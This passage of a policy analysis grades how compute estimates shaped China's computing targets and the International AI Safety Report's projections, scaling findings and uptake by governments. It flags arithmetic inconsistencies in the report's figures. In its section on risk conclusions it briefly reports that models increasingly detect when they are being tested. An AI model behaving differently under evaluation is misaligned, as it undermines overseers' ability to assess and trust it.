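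The ministry helped to set the target and publishes the count that others use to judge progress towards it. The count does not measure whether anyone uses the machines. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely and that those built mainly by local governments and state-owned investors needed to deliver more value. It also distinguished centres with more than 10,000 high-end chips, which can train large models, from centres about a tenth as powerful, which can only adapt or run them. A national total includes both kinds, so a city can help meet the target with a small centre that stands idle.

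The grade for the 2023 target is *supporting*, with moderate confidence. Chinese officials wanted more computing power anyway, but the ministry's count almost certainly determined the size of the target, since a target of 300 would have been pointless if the count had already been 280. Officials do not seem to have reconsidered the target when later counts were several times higher.

### Demand, rivals and budgets

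A government can base a computing target on forecast demand, a rival's capacity or the money it has. Only forecast demand reflects what the computers are for, but it is hard to measure because researchers will queue to use a free or subsidised computer of almost any size.

Matching a rival's computing power makes sense for a government that wants to train models as large as the rival's, because how a model ranks depends partly on how much computing its competitors used. But a target set as a fixed number of chips soon goes out of date, and companies often keep the size of their largest clusters secret. The size of an American company's cluster is also irrelevant to a hospital or a university department.

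A government can set a spending target without a forecast or figures from other countries. But chips get cheaper every year, so the amount of computing the money buys depends on when it is spent. Canada could therefore meet its target with very different amounts of computing, and researchers would learn more from a schedule of purchases than from the total.

The EU may be the first of the four to turn a demand forecast into a legal target. One measure in the impact assessment would set a capacity target in megawatts for 2035, large enough to close the forecast gap. The study's low forecast of that gap is 12 GW and its high forecast is 23 GW, a difference almost as large as all the capacity it counted in the EU in 2025.

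## The International AI Safety Report

About 30 countries have jointly asked scientists to collect evidence on AI for them in the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to reduce it. The report relies on much the same compute figures as officials who write export rules and thresholds. These data pass from analysts to the report and then from the report to a government decision, and each step needs its own grade.

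### Who commissions and writes it

The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support the report. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has final responsibility for the content.

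An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, was the work of 96 experts, and Bengio presented it ahead of a summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) followed in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

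The first edition shows why a yearly report needs updates. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that AI had gained abilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to companies, civil society groups, a group of senior academics and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to accept. They aim to help policymakers but make no policy recommendations.

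Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the US member of the panel in 2025, but the United States is not on the list of members in the 2026 edition. According to that edition's abstract, the panel includes 29 nations, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### The growth of training compute

All three versions give yearly growth rates for training compute and for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance. The earliest figures come from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

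| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth per year | 4 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 1.5 to 3 times | 3 times, with higher uncertainty | 2 to 6 times |
| Compute of the largest models | 40 to 100 times the 2023 level by the end of 2026 | 100 times the 2023 level by the end of 2026, 10,000 times by 2030 | 125 times or about 3,000 times the current level by 2030 |

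The 2025 figure of fourfold annual growth is based on an average for notable models since 2010, while the 2026 figure of fivefold growth covers only the models that used the most compute, so the increase does not prove that growth has sped up. The difference still matters for forecasts, because fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 over five years and fivefold growth by about 3,100.

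The two projections in the last cell contradict each other. Growing fivefold every year takes three years to reach 125 times and five years to reach 3,125 times. The 2026 edition also repeats the earlier projection of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at just over 10²⁶ FLOP, so the three projections can be compared directly:

- 125 times 10²⁶ is 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
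- 3,000 times 10²⁶ is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- 10,000 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ is 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The last two figures roughly agree, so 125 is probably a mistake or a projection from a later starting year. The figure of 125 appears in the key information box at the start of the chapter, the part busy officials are most likely to read, while the figure of 3,000 is in the main text.

The efficiency estimates have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper end of the estimates, developers in 2030 could match a given ability with 10 to 100 times less compute. But the upper end is a sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300 over four years. A 10- to 100-fold cut would require efficiency to improve by a factor of only about 1.8 to 3.2 each year.

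Such reductions could put capable models below governments' compute thresholds. With a hundredfold reduction, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With a 1,300-fold reduction, the developer would need less than 10²³, the level at which the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. The 2026 edition also warns that compute thresholds may work less well now that developers can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

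### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

The May 2024 interim report listed data, chips, money and local electricity supply as potential bottlenecks for larger training runs, but its summary did not assess whether they could be overcome. The January 2025 report stated that "new research suggests that this degree of scaling is likely feasible", referring to a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The research appears to be a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, which examined whether a developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

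The 2026 edition reaches the same conclusion with different figures:

- **Power.** The largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from 1 to 5 in the previous edition. Bengio and colleagues think that American construction can probably support runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts, which does not cover the top of their range.
- **Chips.** Production could allow a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, ten times more than the trend requires. This depends on a single company being able to use a large part of the world's supply. One study puts the largest share at 10 to 40 per cent.
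- **Data.** The public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on nearly that much. Going further would require images, video or text written by AI models.
- **Money.** The largest training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

Money is the least certain of the four. Google DeepMind researchers used Sevilla's analysis in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but pointed out that it shows what is technically possible and offers no evidence that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Bengio and colleagues similarly call future investment a major reason why AI's abilities in the coming years are uncertain. They mention OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, but the plan could change, and OpenAI will also use those data centres to run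 finished models.

After Epoch AI's analysis came out, the report's wording changed from a list of obstacles to a judgement that scaling was likely feasible. If Sevilla and colleagues had found that electricity would run short in 2027, the report could hardly have included the same sentence. The grade for the influence of compute data on the findings about growth and scaling is therefore *decisive*, with high confidence. This result means less than it would for a law, because a finding about compute has to follow from data about compute.

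### Open models and the concentration of computing power

The 2026 edition says the best closed models are "less than one year ahead" of the best open-weight ones, though its chart caption gives the gap as approximately one year. It also says the gap has narrowed since January 2025. The estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 tests into one score. British and American government testers later estimated the gap at four to eight months.

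The report's section on open-weight models also moved, from the chapter on risks in 2025 to the chapter on managing risks in 2026. The 2026 section covers the models' benefits for researchers and poorer countries, as well as how easily users can remove their safeguards.

The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems, so it dropped the 2025 edition's section on the global divide in AI research and development. It does have a chart of where developers released notable models in 2024, which gives the United States 64.5 per cent, China 24.2 per cent and the rest of the world 12.3 per cent. These add up to 101 per cent, so the last figure should probably be 11.3. The chart comes from a Stanford University report that uses Epoch AI's definition of a notable model.

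A separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published figures on computing power in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the panel found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. John Moolenaar cited the same American share from Epoch AI in his December 2025 letter on H200 exports, so both figures probably come from the same data.

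The article also quotes the panel's figure for the 500 largest known clusters, which leaves out hidden clusters. But a few paragraphs earlier, it gives the American share as around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without mentioning this limit.

The panel counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from all other countries. China's share rose from about a quarter to a third in a year. A government worried about Chinese models would find the model count more alarming than the estimate of computing power.

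### The range of progress to 2030

The report's best-known conclusion about the future is that progress could range "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration". The 2026 edition describes this range in more detail, using four scenarios developed by the OECD.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | investment falls, access to computing runs short, or larger training runs bring little benefit |
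| Progress slows | works as a useful assistant | shortages of hardware, energy and data slow growth |
| Progress continues | completes many digital projects that would take a person a month | growth meets no substantial limit before 2030 |
| Progress accelerates | matches or exceeds people at mental work | growth continues or speeds up, and AI does much of the work of improving AI |

Compute projections help show that the last two scenarios are plausible, because they suggest that the world can supply enough chips and power. Without that supply, continued rapid progress would depend almost entirely on better methods. The first two scenarios also remain possible, because developers may run out of money or larger models may stop being worth their cost. The 2026 edition gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved as the scaling laws predicted but which OpenAI discontinued.

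Uncertainty about efficiency widens the range further. Growth in what researchers call effective compute is growth in compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. If compute grew fivefold each year, it would grow about 3,100 times over five years. Over the same period, efficiency would grow 32 times if it doubled each year and about 7,800 times if it grew sixfold each year. Effective compute would therefore grow between 100,000 and 24 million times. The true range is wider because the growth of compute is also uncertain.

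Experts disagree about what more effective compute will achieve. Some expect it to overcome current weaknesses, as it did for earlier models, while others think today's methods have limits that no amount of computing can remove. They also disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two. The median was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

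The International AI Safety Report assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, so a different compute estimate would probably have changed the supporting text but not the 2030 range. Compute data's influence on that range is graded *supporting*, with moderate confidence.

The 2026 edition reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and that the length of such tasks doubled about every seven months. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, put one model at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tests become unreliable beyond that length, but an eightfold rise within a year is much faster than the trend in the report. These results make the stalled scenario less plausible than it was in February, and they come from tests of models, not from a new estimate of compute.

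### Conclusions about risk

The International AI Safety Report bases its main conclusions about present dangers on tests and incidents. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and companies' own reports of criminals and state-linked groups using their models. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

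These findings do not depend on the compute estimates in Epoch AI's database. Compute figures give them context, since faster growth leaves officials less time to prepare for the next set of abilities. Test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to detect when they are being tested.

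### Reliance on Epoch AI

Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI were in the group that wrote the 2025 edition, and Ho also worked on the 2026 edition. Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, was an informal reviewer in 2026. The 2026 edition credits Epoch AI as the source of at least five charts, on test scores, training compute, training costs, company revenue and how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI therefore supplied much of the data and also helped to interpret them, as it did when Sevilla advised the European Commission on its threshold.

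The strongest objection is to estimates that companies do not confirm. The caption of the 2025 compute chart gave their expected accuracy as within a factor of two, or within a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclose little, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI's own guide gives a wider margin for GPT-4, a factor of up to 31. The caption of the similar chart in 2026 gives no margin.

A wrong estimate of one model's size has less effect on the calculated growth rate. In a series from 2012 to 2025, an error of a factor of five in the last value changes a growth rate of 5 times a year to about 4.4 or 5.7. Compute would still be growing very fast, but the data might not be enough to distinguish fourfold from fivefold growth, because the difference is hardly larger than the resulting error in the growth rate.

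The International AI Safety Report partly answers the objection. It lists the lack of information from developers as a central problem for policymakers, and it marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk. Epoch AI's work has no asterisk because Epoch is a research institute, so the asterisks don't show how many findings depend on it. Review by companies is another safeguard in principle. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on both editions and OpenAI on the second, and each knows the true figures for its own models. But a company that keeps its training compute secret has little reason to correct an outsider's estimate of it.

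Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems, made a broader criticism. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he welcomed the first edition's account of the problems in AI safety but objected that it looked mainly for technical ways to reduce risk. He also argued that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. The 2026 edition has a section on how societies can resist and recover from harm, including through emergency plans, insurance and stockpiles of medicines. The edition does not present this section as a reply to Dobbe, but he was one of its informal reviewers.

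### What governments have done with it

Several governments have publicised the report, but this publicity does not amount to a decision. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page last updated in June 2026, introduces the findings and names Australia's panel member. According to the announcement of the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings would "inform discussions" at the Indian summit.

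Ministers from Britain, France and India wrote forewords, but none cited a figure on compute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who promised 20,000 more GPUs, called for "fair access to compute and data" in his. India had approved its public computing programme in March 2024, before the interim version came out, so the report could not have prompted it. The foreword gave Vaishnaw a chance to present an existing policy to an international audience, the kind of use Boswell calls symbolic.

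Officials could also get compute figures directly from Epoch AI, as the Commerce Department and the European Commission did. Even DSIT, which published the report's first edition in January 2025 and had its chief scientific adviser on the panel, used Epoch AI's database that July for its evidence on public computing.

The report may have been the source of one figure used in a government decision. Matt Clifford's plan of January 2025 assumed that computing needs would grow fourfold every year, the same rate as in the report's interim version eight months earlier, but he could equally have taken it from Epoch AI. His twentyfold target does not follow from that growth rate.

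The report could also reach governments less visibly, through its panel, whose members in 2025 included Khan at the Commerce Department and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office. Both offices were working on compute limits at about that time. A draft may influence an official who never cites it, an effect Weiss called enlightenment.

The idea most likely to have spread this way is the "evidence dilemma": governments may choose bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. The UN panel's preliminary report describes the same dilemma. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reported that the panel would present its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But Bengio is a chair of both projects, so the similarity is weak evidence that governments had adopted the idea.

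The grade for the report's influence on governments is "cannot be determined" because these documents show officials sponsoring, reviewing and introducing the report, but don't link any decision to its findings. The grade could rise to *supporting* if a ministerial submission or a law's explanatory notes cited the report's finding on scaling to 2030 as a reason for the size or timing of a measure.
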